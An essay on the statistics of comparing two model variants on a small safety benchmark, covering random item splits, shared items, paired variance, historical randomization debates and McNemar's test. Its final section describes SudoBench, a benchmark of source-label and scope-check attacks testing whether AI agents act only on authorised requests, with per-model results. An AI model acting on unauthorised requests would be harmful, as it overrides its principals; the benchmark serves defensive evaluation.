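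In the running example, each variant's rates have a variance of 0.09 and the item correlation is 0.9, so Var(*s*) = 0.09 + 0.09 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.342. Dividing by 100 items gives a variance of 0.00342 and a standard deviation of 5.8 points, slightly less than the 6.0 for identical variants. The standard deviation would be 5.2 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 4.2 points at a correlation of zero.

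So the more the variants differ in which items are hard for them, the less a random split disturbs the comparison. The textbook calls this "a little puzzling" and explains it through the sign of the correlation. When the correlation is positive and one group happens to get items on which it has high rates, the other group is left with items on which it has low rates, which widens the gap. When the correlation is negative, the other group is left with items on which it also has high rates, so the two errors partly cancel.

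The book checks this with a simulation of 100 units, 60 of them treated. The simulation keeps the same control outcomes and the same treated outcomes, and changes only how they are paired within units. The variance of the estimated effect is 0.036 when every unit has the same effect, 0.020 when the pairing is random and 0.007 when the highest treated outcomes are paired with the lowest control ones. Two variants of one base model are likely to be much closer to the first case, so a team should not count on varying effects to reduce the variance much.

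A split gives no direct information about the covariance, because no item has a response from both variants. Neyman estimated the variance from the spread within each group and left out the unknown part. This estimate is too large on average, by the variance of the item-by-item differences *p*ᵢA − *p*ᵢB divided by *N*, unless those differences are all equal. In the simulation, the estimate averaged 0.036 under all three pairings, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 94.7%, 98.9% and 100% of runs respectively.

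### Adding response noise

A team never sees true failure rates, only responses. Let *w* be the average response variance per item, averaged over the two variants, with one response to each item. Each variant's observed failure rate is a mean of *N*/2 responses, so response noise contributes 2*w*/*N* to its variance on average, or 4*w*/*N* for the two together. The full variance of the observed difference under a random split is

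Var(*s*)/*N* + 4*w*/*N*.

For the running example, *w* is 0.0375 and the second term is 0.0015. The total variance is 0.00492, which gives a standard deviation of 7.0 points. Two variants that are equally safe overall will therefore appear to differ by 5 points or more in about 48% of comparisons, and by 10 points or more in about 15%. Item assignment accounts for roughly 70% of the variance.

The usual formula for comparing two independent proportions already accounts for nearly all of this. With a failure rate of 15% and 50 responses per variant, the variance is 0.15 × 0.85 × (1/50 + 1/50) = 0.0051, so the standard error is 7.1 points. A team that reports this standard error has included the uncertainty from chance imbalance, and slightly overstated it, because the formula doesn't adjust for differences between the variants in which items are hard. The formula works only with one response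 per item. In the four-item example, the team had ten responses per item, and counting them all as independent observations made the standard error far too small.

Sampling more responses per item helps less than spreading the same number of responses over more items. Ten responses per item cut the noise term to 0.00015 but leave Var(*s*)/*N* unchanged, so the standard deviation falls only from 7.0 points to 6.0. The same 1,000 responses spread over 1,000 similar items, one each, would reduce it to 2.2 points. However, writing 900 more good items is much harder than resampling a model.

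### Precedents in search and translation

Researchers who evaluate search engines faced the problem of small, uneven item sets decades ago. They run competing systems on a set of topics, each a description of something a user wants to find, and compare the average scores. In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) used results from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, to study how often researchers would change their conclusion about which system was better if they repeated the test with the same number of different topics. They measured these error rates for sets of up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger ones. The rates were higher than they expected, and they urged particular care when a test uses few topics.

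In those comparisons, both systems were tested on the same topics within each set, so a hard topic lowered both scores. The conclusion could still change from one set to another because the systems had different strengths. In a split design, each variant gets different items, so a hard item lowers only one score. If two variants mostly do poorly on the same items, a split design should therefore produce more reversals than a shared set of the same size. The retrieval error rates do not apply directly to safety tests because they depend on the systems and the scoring measure.

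*Topic set size design* (Sakai, 2015) describes a later experiment in which Voorhees split 100 TREC topics in half at random and counted how often the two halves disagreed about statistically significant results. She concluded that 50 topics were clearly too few for an unstable measure such as precision at ten, the share of the first ten results that are relevant. Even with stable measures, she advised being sceptical of a conclusion based on only one test collection. Sakai also recalls that in 1975 Jones and Van Rijsbergen considered fewer than 75 topics of no real value and 250 minimally acceptable, while test collections in his time typically had 50 to 100. A single safe-or-unsafe response is a coarser measure than precision at ten, so results from 50 items per variant probably deserve at least as much suspicion.

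Sanderson and Zobel (2005) were less pessimistic in *Information retrieval system evaluation*. They found that earlier empirical work had overestimated the error of significance tests, and that the t-test was highly reliable, far more so than a large percentage difference between systems alone. They recommended using more topics and assessing each in less detail, which agrees with the arithmetic for repeated responses above.

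A case from machine translation is much closer to a split design. At WMT, an annual conference that ranks translation systems, human annotators score a sample of each system's output. From 2019, annotators in some of the evaluations saw whole documents, each translated by one system. The organisers drew each annotator's documents at random from a pool covering all the systems, so two systems might be scored on different documents.

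In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) charted the average score of every system on every document that annotators had judged for English-to-Lithuanian translation in 2019. Scores varied clearly by document as well as by system. Some documents were easy for most systems and others were hard for most, although the human translations scored well throughout. Two systems of similar quality could therefore change places in the rankings because one was judged on harder documents.

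The chart shows that the difficulty was uneven, but Knowles did not measure how many rankings this changed. The paper's simulations concern another weakness of the same procedure. WMT rescaled each annotator's scores against the other translations in the same workload, so a system gained from appearing alongside bad translations. Removing the human translations and recalculating changed the order of the remaining systems in 18 of 25 rankings based on whole documents, compared with 4 of 21 based on separate sentences. These counts are evidence about the rescaling and should not be cited as the effect of document difficulty.

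Sampling whole documents, like assigning whole template families, increases chance imbalance because it multiplies the variance of the gap between halves by roughly the design effect. In the earlier example of 20 families of five items with *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the standard deviation of the gap rises from 6.0 points to 10.4. The simplest remedy Knowles suggests for WMT is to ensure that annotators score every system on the same subset of documents.

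## Whether chance imbalance makes a comparison biased

A random split into equal halves gives an unbiased comparison in the statistical sense, even when one variant happens to get the harder half. People often call such a comparison biased, but in statistics bias means being wrong on average over all the splits the team could have drawn. Every split has an equally likely mirror image in which the variants swap halves. Across the two splits, each variant gets every item exactly once, so the two estimates average to the true difference over the whole list. This holds whatever the items are like and however much the variants differ.

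The one split that the team actually drew can still be wrong. Apart from response noise, its error in the difference A − B is

(*s̄*A − *s̄*B)/2,

where *s̄*A and *s̄*B are the mean summed failure rates of the items that went to A and to B. When A gets 12 of the running example's 20 hard items and B gets 8, the two means are 0.36 and 0.24, and the comparison is off by 6 points to A's disadvantage. A team that knows which items are hard can work this out before it runs either variant.

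The team can usually only estimate difficulty with a score. With an *R*² of 0.6, each standard deviation of imbalance in the score implies an expected error of about 4.5 points. The team then knows the error's direction and likely size, although the part of difficulty that the score misses remains uncertain.

### The Lanarkshire milk experiment

Repairing an uneven draw by hand can bias a comparison, as a 1930 nutrition study in Lanarkshire, Scotland, shows. Researchers planned to give milk to 10,000 schoolchildren for four months and keep another 10,000 as controls. Head teachers picked the children by ballot or alphabetically. If a group had too many well-fed or ill-nourished children, they substituted others "in order to obtain a more level selection", according to the official report quoted in *The Power of Twins*. William Sealy Gosset, who published under the name Student, called this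 "a fatal mistake" in 1931. The controls started out heavier than the milk drinkers by about three months' growth and taller by about four months' growth. He suspected that the teachers had unconsciously moved needier children into the milk group.

Senn (2022), in *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment*, points out that the controls were the tallest of the three groups (controls, raw milk and pasteurised milk) in six of the seven age groups for boys and all seven for girls. If chance alone had decided which group was tallest, a result this extreme would occur less than once in 100,000 times. Random allocation of some 18,000 children would typically have left a height gap of a few hundredths of an inch, whereas children of those ages grow more than half an inch in four months. The imbalance was bias in the strict sense, because the teachers' substitutions tended in the same direction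 across the county and recruiting more children would not have helped.

A team that draws a random split, reads both halves and swaps a few prompts until the halves seem balanced is doing what the teachers did. In the running example, swapping one hard item for one easy item moves the comparison by 3 points. Two well-meant swaps can shift it as much as the 12 to 8 draw did, and they are more likely to shift it in the direction the person hopes for.

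Student did not object to balance itself. He proposed finding about 50 pairs of identical twins and tossing a coin in each pair to decide which twin got raw milk and which got pasteurised. He expected more reliable results from these pairs than from the 20,000 children.

### Student and Fisher on balanced layouts

In farm trials, which he knew much better, Student was willing to do without random assignment. Soil fertility tends to change gradually across a field, so neighbouring plots are alike. Ziliak (2011), who firmly favours Student's approach, quotes in *Field Experiments in Economics* his 1911 advice to arrange plots so that both varieties are "affected as far as possible by the same causes". The layout Student later defended repeats the pattern A B B A across the field, which cancels the effect of any steady gradient.

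R. A. Fisher, who developed the theory of randomization at the Rothamsted agricultural station, thought this gave up a valid estimate of error. His author's note to *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) distinguishes that aim from increasing precision, which he said experimenters had confused with it. A fixed pattern may be very precise, but it offers no set of equally likely alternatives against which to judge the result. Fisher's side also wanted balance, provided that whatever the balancing left open was decided at random. Wishart (1932), in *Methods of Field Experimentation and the Statistical Analysis of the Results*, recommends dividing a field into blocks of similar land and randomizing within each. In his potato example, differences between blocks made up about a quarter of the total variation, and the analysis removed them from the error.

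Barbacki and Fisher (1936) tested the two sides' claims directly in *A Test of the Supposed Precision of Systematic Arrangements*. They took yields from a field sown with a single variety of wheat and labelled the strips A B B A, as though there were two varieties. Any difference between A and B was therefore error, and it came to 1.745% of the mean yield. If they had chosen at random between A B B A and B A A B for each group of four strips, the standard error would have been 0.699%. The fixed layout's own data gave an estimated standard error of 0.659%, so two identical "varieties" differed by 2.6 standard errors, which most researchers would have called significant. Analysing the strips in pairs would have given an estimate of 0.897%, and the design did not determine which estimate was right.

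One field is too little evidence for their conclusion that the systematic layout was less precise. Their random procedure could have produced the same fixed pattern, so they were comparing a single error with the typical size of many. The evidence on the error estimate is stronger. When they divided the field into six smaller trials, A came out ahead in all six, which suggests that fertility happened to line up with the lettering.

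Student's last paper on the question, a comparison of balanced and random layouts, appeared in 1938, the year after he died. Neyman and Pearson (1938), in *Note on some points in student's paper*, explained parts of it that he had meant to revise. Student argued that a balanced layout has a smaller real error than the usual formula gives, so significance tests on it are conservative. They miss more small differences but detect more large ones. In a 1935 discussion that Ziliak quotes, Neyman had conceded that the error estimate for such layouts was "not quite correct". He thought the important question was which method's inaccuracies were numerically smaller.

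The running example supports Student if we assume that whatever the score misses is split between the halves as if by chance. If the team balances its halves exactly on a score with an *R*² of 0.6, the standard deviation of the observed difference drops from 7.0 points to 5.4. With the ordinary formula for two proportions, the team still needs a difference of about 14 points for significance at the 5% level, so the false positive rate falls from about 5% to 1%. The chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points falls from 28% to 23%, while the chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points rises from 80% to 87%. Barbacki and Fisher called this kind of defence a "back-handed compliment", since it amounts to praising a method for overlooking real effects. A better error estimate would recover those effects, but only if the assumption holds.

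The order of benchmark items may well be related to their difficulty. Item lists are often written in a pattern, such as a plain request followed by the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. If a team gives odd-numbered items to A and even-numbered items to B, and the 20 hard items all have even numbers, two identical variants will have expected failure rates of 0% and 30%. Assigning items in the order A B B A would balance that list but not one whose pattern repeats every four items. Matthews (2026) describes a long history of the same mistake in medicine. The Danish physician Johannes Fibiger called for "randomly selected" patients in 1898, then allocated them by alternate days of admission. Matthews calls the belief behind this, that patients already arrive in a random enough order, the quasirandomness fallacy.

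Fisher seems to have been more flexible about bad draws than his writings suggest. Branson, Dasgupta and Rubin (2015), in *Improving Covariate Balance in 2^K Factorial Designs via Rerandomization*, report that he advised redrawing until the allocation was acceptable. Rubin heard this from William Cochran, who had heard it from Fisher. Redrawing is compatible with Fisher's theory if the rule for rejecting splits uses only information about the items, is fixed beforehand and treats the two halves alike. In the earlier four-item list, where the possible gaps were 50, 30 and 20 points, a team might reject any split with a gap of 50. The four remaining splits have errors of +30, −30, +20 and −20, which still average zero. Branson and colleagues stress that a randomization test must then compare the result only with splits that the rule would have accepted.

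### What the error bar already includes

Suppose the team did none of this and just ran a randomly drawn split. Valid inference does not need balanced groups, Stephen Senn argues in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (2013), because the error bar allows for the imbalance that randomization typically produces. Critics of randomization sometimes object that items can differ in endless ways, so some important difference between the halves is practically certain and the result can't be trusted. But the number of unmeasured factors doesn't matter, because they can affect the comparison only through the outcome, and the spread of outcomes already contains their combined effect. Fisher had written, in a line that Matthews quotes, that randomization "relieves the experimenter from the anxiety" of estimating innumerable disturbing causes.

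Senn also argues that the analysis should use anything the experimenter knows that predicts the outcome. People who cite the first half of his argument sometimes leave this out. He compares it to betting on whether two dice will total ten. Before anyone rolls, the chance is 1 in 12. If one die is already on the table showing a two, the chance is zero. If that die is hidden under a cup, 1 in 12 is still the right answer.

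In the 100-item comparison, a difficulty score partly shows which variant the random assignment happened to favor. The table is for two equally safe variants, a score with an *R*² of 0.6, and the usual 95% interval of about ±14 points, unadjusted for the score.

| Imbalance in the score (standard deviations) | Expected error | Chance that the interval contains the true difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 99% |
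| 1 | 4.5 points | 96% |
| 2 | 9 points | 82% |

Averaged over all random splits, the interval contains the true value about 95% of the time, so a team with no information about its items can honestly report it as a 95% interval. A team that can see that its halves are two standard deviations apart should not, because the interval contains the true value in only 82% of such splits. Adjusting for the score would bring the estimate closer to the truth and narrow the interval. Adjustment is worthwhile even when the halves look balanced, because the unadjusted interval is then wider than it needs to be.

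### Why not to test for balance

When a team has randomised properly, it already knows that chance produced any imbalance between the two halves. A significance test on the halves only checks whether chance could have produced the imbalance, so any significant result is a false alarm. Teams still commonly run this test and proceed if it finds no difference. Senn made the case against such baseline tests in clinical trials in 1994.

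The p-value is also a poor measure of how much an imbalance distorts a comparison. If the hard items are divided 12 to 8, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.45, yet the expected gap between identical variants is 6 points. A 14 to 6 division doubles that gap to 12 points, but its p-value of 0.08 is still not significant at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 similar items, an imbalance that produced a gap of about 1.2 points would be statistically significant.

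Fixed thresholds for balance also have problems. Branson (2018), in *Is My Matched Dataset As-If Randomized, More, or Less?*, discusses a common rule of thumb in matched observational studies, that group means should differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations. He notes that researchers may disagree about what counts as adequate balance. If applied to random halves of a 100-item list, the rule would reject about 62% of splits, and in the running example it would still allow a gap of up to 3 points.

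It is more useful to report the mean difficulty score and topic counts in each half, and to estimate how much the imbalance affects failure rates: "A received 12 of the 20 hard items, which should raise its failure rate relative to B's by about 6 points." The team should report the adjusted estimate next to the raw one. Before seeing any results, it should choose which variables to adjust for based on which predict failure, rather than which turned out most uneven.

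Balance tests are still good for finding broken randomization. If a script may have a bug, or someone may have moved items by hand, the team needs to know whether chance could have produced the split. Such a check would have been useful for the heights in Lanarkshire.

### Choosing the best split outright

If imbalance is undesirable and the team can measure it, a random draw seems wasteful. Maximilian Kasy develops this argument in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize, and What They Could Do Instead* (2016). The expected error of a randomised design is an average over the splits it might produce, so it cannot be lower than the expected error of the best split. An experimenter who can rank the splits should therefore use the best one. On the four-item list, a random split has a standard deviation of 36 points, while the best split is always off by 20.

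The 20-point error will always favour the same variant, but the team can easily fix this by picking the best pair of halves and tossing one coin to decide which variant gets which. Swapping the halves only reverses the sign of the assignment error, so the toss makes the estimate unbiased without increasing its expected squared error. The toss doesn't meet Fisher's other requirement, however, because it has only two possible outcomes. A randomization test therefore can't return a p-value below one half, and the error bar has to come from a model of how difficulty relates to the score.

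How much chance imbalance matters depends on who needs convincing. In *A Theory of Experimenters* (2020), Abhijit Banerjee, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues model an experimenter who wants to perform well by their own beliefs and to satisfy an audience that may hold quite different ones. For any fixed assignment, a sceptic can hold beliefs under which it misleads. Randomising protects against all such beliefs at once, and they find that it is the best choice when the sample is large and robustness to the audience's doubts matters. Choosing the split can be better when the sample is very small or the experimenter has no one else to persuade.

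In the earlier self-harm example, B was 5.5 points worse than A because of ten items that the base model's difficulty score rated as easy. A sceptic might worry that B's developer could choose halves that balance perfectly on that score but send all ten items to A, making the expected difference between the variants zero. A random split would send all ten to A about once in 1,700 draws. An outsider who sees only the balanced scores cannot tell whether the developer chose the split dishonestly or got it by chance.

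Fisher had made a similar point in a 1938 letter, which describes an experiment as "unbiased by the Devil's machinations". Senn (2014) opens *Fisher's game with the devil* with this letter, followed by the statistician James Berger's remark that guarding against the worst case is clearly appropriate only when an intelligent opponent controls the outcome. Item difficulty is not an intelligent opponent, but a developer with a stake in the result is closer to one. A published claim that one product is safer than another therefore needs a random draw much more than an internal comparison between two training runs does. For a published claim, the team should also fix the random seed in a way that outsiders can check, because someone who tries many seeds can choose the split.

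### Redrawing after seeing the results

The arguments for redrawing apply only if the team decides to redraw before it knows the variants' results. Suppose two variants are equally safe, but a team hopes that B is safer and, each time the results disappoint it, draws a new split and runs both variants again. B has about an 8% chance of appearing at least 10 points safer in one draw, and a 33% chance with up to five draws. If the team reports the best of five, B looks safer by an average of 8 points. The chance of a significant result in B's favour rises from about 2% with one draw to 11% with five and 37% with twenty, and the write-up would show an ordinary random split.

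Redrawing can also bias a comparison, less obviously, when the team favours neither variant. Suppose A really is 10 points worse, but the team assumes that any gap above 10 points comes from an unlucky draw, and redraws whenever it sees one. The gaps in the results it keeps will average about 4.5 points, less than half the true difference.

Probably the most tempting version starts with a real imbalance. B does badly, someone checks the items, finds that B received 12 of the 20 hard ones, and asks for a fairer split. If B had done well, nobody would have checked. If the team redrew every split that gave B 12 or more hard items but kept splits that were equally uneven in B's favor, B would on average look 2.4 points safer than it is.

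The imbalance in that case is real, and the team can adjust for it without discarding any data. If the team has already run a second split, it should keep the responses from both splits. About half of the items will have switched variants between splits, so the team will have answers from both variants for about 50 items.

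## Giving both variants every item

In the running example, a random split that gives one variant 12 of the 20 hard items and the other 8 puts the expected failure rates of two equally safe variants 6 points apart. If both variants answer all 100 items, including the 20 hard ones, both expected rates are 15%. An item that is hard for both variants adds about the same amount to each rate, so its difficulty cancels out when the team subtracts one rate from the other. Each item then contributes only response noise and any difference between the variants on that item.

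Giving both variants all 100 items takes 200 responses instead of 100. A team that can collect only 100 responses will still usually do better by giving both variants the same 50 items than by splitting the full list between them.

### The variance of a paired difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a large population of possible items. If two models answer separate samples of *n* items each, the variances of their mean scores add up. If they answer the same *n* items, the covariance between their true rates reduces the variance of the difference:

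Var(difference) = (*S*A² + *S*B² − 2*S*AB + 2*w*)/*n*.

As before, *S*A² and *S*B² are the variances of the two variants' true failure rates across items, *S*AB is their covariance and *w* is the average response variance. The noise term keeps its full weight because the randomness in A's and B's responses to an item is independent. The covariance is subtracted in the variance of a crossed design but added in that of a random split. If the items that are hard for one variant tend to be hard for the other, the crossed design therefore becomes more precise and the split less precise.

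In the running example, the first three terms come to 0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.081 = 0.018, and response noise adds 0.075. With 100 shared items, the standard deviation of the difference is 3.0 points, compared with 5.0 points for two separate samples of 100 items each. If the team is making a claim only about these 100 items, the 0.018 drops out and the standard deviation is 2.7 points. With that standard deviation, two equally safe variants appear to differ by 5 points or more in about 7% of comparisons, compared with 48% for a random split of the same list.

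Miller illustrates the gain with two models whose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. His formula gives a reduction in variance of a half, from 1/6 to 1/12, but he reports a third. The same error affects his estimate that a benchmark needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time. Under the same assumptions, which include zero response noise, the correct figure is 727.

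Giving both variants the same items does not solve the problem of near-duplicates. If fine-tuning has weakened variant B against one template, B will probably fail on all five items made from it, and those five differences provide little more information than one. Miller gives a version of the paired standard error that allows for clusters of related items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for clusters tripled the standard error of a single model's score.

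### How closely two models' scores agree

The gain from giving both variants every item depends on how strongly their item scores correlate. The first widely cited figures for this correlation came from capability tests. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of that year's frontier models on popular benchmarks. These were different models rather than variants of one model.

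Response noise also makes the correlation between observed scores lower than the correlation between true rates. In the running example, the true rates have a correlation of 0.9, but single responses from the two variants have a correlation of 0.081/0.1275 = 0.64. If Anthropic's figures came from single responses, the top of its range is compatible with true correlations of about 0.9.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used millions of question-level results to separate the two sources of variation. He calls variation from the choice of questions "data noise" and variation from sampling different answers to the same question "prediction noise", which is the same as response noise. His example is two models that get about half the questions right on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions.

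| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing removes most of the data noise, and averaging removes most of the prediction noise. Using only one leaves almost all of the other noise in place, so using both gives the largest gain.

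When different finished models were compared on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from paired data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The running example has a similar ratio, √0.018/√0.075 ≈ 0.49. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was only about a sixth, which would require an item correlation of about 0.99 in the running example. Two fine-tuned variants of one base model closely resemble those training runs, so the assumed correlation of 0.9 may well be too low.

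Wang also found that the variance of a paired difference with one answer per question is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a model's accuracy, so the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For a failure rate of 15% on 100 items, this rule gives 3.6 points, a little more than the 3.0 calculated above. A team with no data of its own can use the rule for planning. However, all of Wang's measurements come from tests whose questions have correct answers, and a fine-tune aimed at one kind of harm could change the order of item difficulty more than ordinary training does.

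### The same number of runs

Suppose a team has *N* items and can collect at most *N* responses. It can split the items at random, *N*/2 to each variant, or give both variants the same *N*/2 randomly chosen items. Each variant produces *N*/2 responses either way, so response noise contributes 4*w*/*N* to the variance under both designs. The designs differ only in how much error the choice of items adds.

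For the split, that error is Var(*s*)/*N*, where *s*ᵢ = *p*ᵢA + *p*ᵢB is the item's failure rate summed over both variants. For the crossed design, let *d*ᵢ = *p*ᵢA − *p*ᵢB be the difference between the variants on an item. The team measures the average of *d* on a random half of the list. By the earlier formula for a sample drawn without replacement, the variance of that average is

(1 − 1/2) × Var(*d*)/(*N*/2) = Var(*d*)/*N*.

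If both variants' rates have variance *S*² and correlation *r*, then Var(*s*) = 2*S*²(1 + *r*) and Var(*d*) = 2*S*²(1 − *r*). Leaving out response noise, the split's variance is therefore

(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)

times as large as the crossed design's. At *r* = 0.9, that is 19 times.

This ratio applies when the *N* items are the whole target. If they are themselves a sample from a population of possible items, the average difference on the list, even when measured perfectly, will differ somewhat from the population's average difference. This sampling error has variance Var(*d*)/*N* under either design. Adding it gives 4*S*²/*N* for the split and 4*S*²(1 − *r*)/*N* for the crossed design, so the ratio falls to 1/(1 − *r*), or 10 at *r* = 0.9.

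Response noise further reduces the difference between the designs. The last column of the table includes this noise, using the running example's values for everything except *r*.

| Item correlation *r* | Variance ratio, list is the whole target | Variance ratio, list is a sample | Ratio for the whole list, with response noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
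| 0.7 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 10 | 2.9 |

At *r* = 0.9, the standard deviation of the observed difference is 7.0 points for the split and 4.1 points for 50 shared items. This advantage is much smaller than the factor of 19 suggests, but a split would still need nearly three times as many items and responses to be as precise.

The crossed design is more precise whenever the covariance is positive, even if one variant's rates vary more than the other's. The split would be more precise only if items that are hard for one variant tended to be easy for the other, which is unlikely for two versions of the same model.

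A split has the advantage of trying every item at least once. If only two of the 100 items ever draw an unsafe response, a random 50 will miss both about a quarter of the time. A team mainly searching for failures may prefer the wider coverage, but to compare the variants it would also have to run each failing item, and some of the items that drew safe responses, on the other variant. Rechecking only the failures would find items that both variants fail but miss those that the first variant passed and the other would fail.

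### Repeated responses and shared randomness

Once both variants have answered every item, most of the remaining error is response noise, which more responses can reduce. In the running example, ten responses per item from each variant lower the standard deviation from 2.7 points to 0.9 for a claim about the 100 items, and from 3.0 to 1.6 for a claim about the wider population. When the items were split between the variants, the same tenfold increase in responses only lowered the standard deviation from 7.0 points to 6.0, because the halves were still unequal.

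Repeated responses also let a team estimate its own item correlation, but an item's measured rate still contains some response noise, which makes the differences between variants look more variable than they are. Wang corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of that noise. In his test with five answers per question, omitting the correction produced a 70% error in the estimated data noise, even with 2,000 questions.

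Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove response noise, unless the team wants to study the model at that temperature. Doing so can move variance from the responses into the items. In his example of a true-or-false test, it triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also change the average score, so the team would no longer be measuring the model as people use it.

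A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it computes, so another way to reduce the noise is to give both variants' samplers the same random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) does this with a sampler that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If two variants assign the same probabilities at some point in a response, they pick the same token there.

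Sharing randomness between the variants leaves each one's distribution of responses unchanged, so the expected difference in scores does not change. The variance of that difference falls by twice the covariance that the shared randomness creates between the two scores. In a comparison of two small Llama models on multiple-choice computer science questions, it took 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference with the same accuracy. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models, and there was none for very different ones.

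Shared random numbers suit fine-tuned variants of one base model because the variants use the same set of tokens, but safety responses are harder to couple than multiple-choice answers. Once the variants choose different words, they continue from different texts, and the shared numbers probably have less effect. Wang regards a fixed random seed as brittle and useful only for the exact same model, which is a stricter view than the Llama results support. Refusals often become apparent in the first few words, before similar variants have diverged much, so the method is worth trying on a few items. It requires control over the sampler, and it doesn't help when the items are split between the variants, because no item then gets a response from both.

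### Counting the items on which the variants disagree

When each variant responds once to every item, each item has one of four outcomes. Suppose the running example's 100 items turn out as follows.

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 79 | 9 |
| **A unsafe** | 2 | 10 |

Variant A fails 12 of the 100 items and variant B fails 19. The 89 items with the same verdict for both variants provide no evidence about which is safer. Of the other 11, called discordant items, B alone fails 9 and A alone fails 2.

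McNemar's exact test asks how surprising that division would be if each discordant item were equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *n* discordant items, of which the smaller group contains *m*, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2ⁿ,

with a maximum of 1. For 9 to 2, that is 2 × (1 + 11 + 55)/2,048 = 0.065. Comparing 12 out of 100 with 19 out of 100 as though they came from unrelated items would give about 0.17.

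The formula also shows that the test cannot reach p < 0.05 with five or fewer discordant items, however many items the variants agreed on. The most extreme result with five is five to none, which has a two-sided p-value of 2/32 = 0.0625, and with fewer items the smallest possible p-value is larger. With six discordant items, the test can reach p < 0.05 only if all six go the same way.

| Discordant items | Most even division with p < 0.05 | Exact p-value | Gap in failure rates on 100 items |
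|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | at least 0.0625 | – |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 6 points |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 | 7 points |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 0.039 | 8 points |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 0.035 | 9 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 | 10 points |

The running example would have about nine discordant items on average, so its variants' observed results would typically need to differ by 7 points.

The exact test is stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal level of 5%, the rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false positive rate averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario, although the method doesn't guarantee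 this. For a split of 9 to 2, the mid-p value is 0.065 − 0.027 = 0.039, and even 5 to 0 is significant, at 0.031. A team should choose a version before seeing the results, because a small benchmark can easily produce a result that is significant under only one of them.

Software may choose the version of the test without the user noticing. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, uses the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and a continuity-corrected approximation above that. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting either version. The library also has a test for items with several responses each, where counting discordant items no longer works. This test randomly flips the sign of each item's difference between the models and checks how often the average is at least as large as the observed one.

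Two variants can be so alike that a benchmark has little chance of ranking them. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in which systems make routing decisions in twelve languages, has a test set of 322 items. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on only 3.6% of them, or about 12 items per pair. At the benchmark's 1% significance level, an exact test on 12 discordant items would need at least 11 to favour the same system, a gap of 10 items. The largest gap among the five is 9 items, or 2.8 points.

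This close agreement is still informative, because two systems that disagree on 12 of 322 items cannot differ by more than 3.7 percentage points on that list. If the items had been split between the systems, a non-significant result would be compatible with a much larger real difference.

### SudoBench's 45 scenarios

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's exact test on sets of 45, about the size of a small safety benchmark. It tested whether AI agents act only on authorised requests. Each scenario has two versions with the same request, one authorised and one not. The agent passes only if it acts in the first and holds back in the second, so an agent that always refuses scores zero.

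The researchers ran ten models with and without extra information about authority. One addition was a label on each document naming its author and stating whether the system had verified them. Another was a list of permitted actions. For a given model, these set-ups are variants, just as two system prompts would be. The researchers tested each set-up on the same 45 scenarios in each of three attack families. In the source-label family, a document's author may or may not be a verified colleague. In the scope-check family, the author is always verified, but the requested action may or may not be permitted.

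| Model | Information added | Attack family | Passed only without it | Passed only with it | Change in pass rate | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Author labels | Source-label | 0 | 19 | +42.2 points | below 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | Permitted actions | Source-label | 1 | 8 | +15.6 points | 0.039 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Permitted actions | Scope-check | 4 | 12 | +17.8 points | 0.077 |
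| MiniMax M2.7 | Permitted actions | Source-label | 1 | 4 | +6.7 points | 0.375 |
| GPT-5.4 | Author labels | Scope-check | 3 | 0 | −6.7 points | 0.250 |

Although both changes rest on 45 scenarios, GPT-5.4's 15.6-point change is significant and MiniMax M2.7's 17.8-point change is not. GPT-5.4's result changed on nine scenarios, one of them in the wrong direction, while MiniMax M2.7's changed on 16, four of them in the wrong direction. Readers can't work out these counts from pass rates alone, so a team that publishes a crossed comparison should report both discordant counts, meaning the number of scenarios that changed in each direction.

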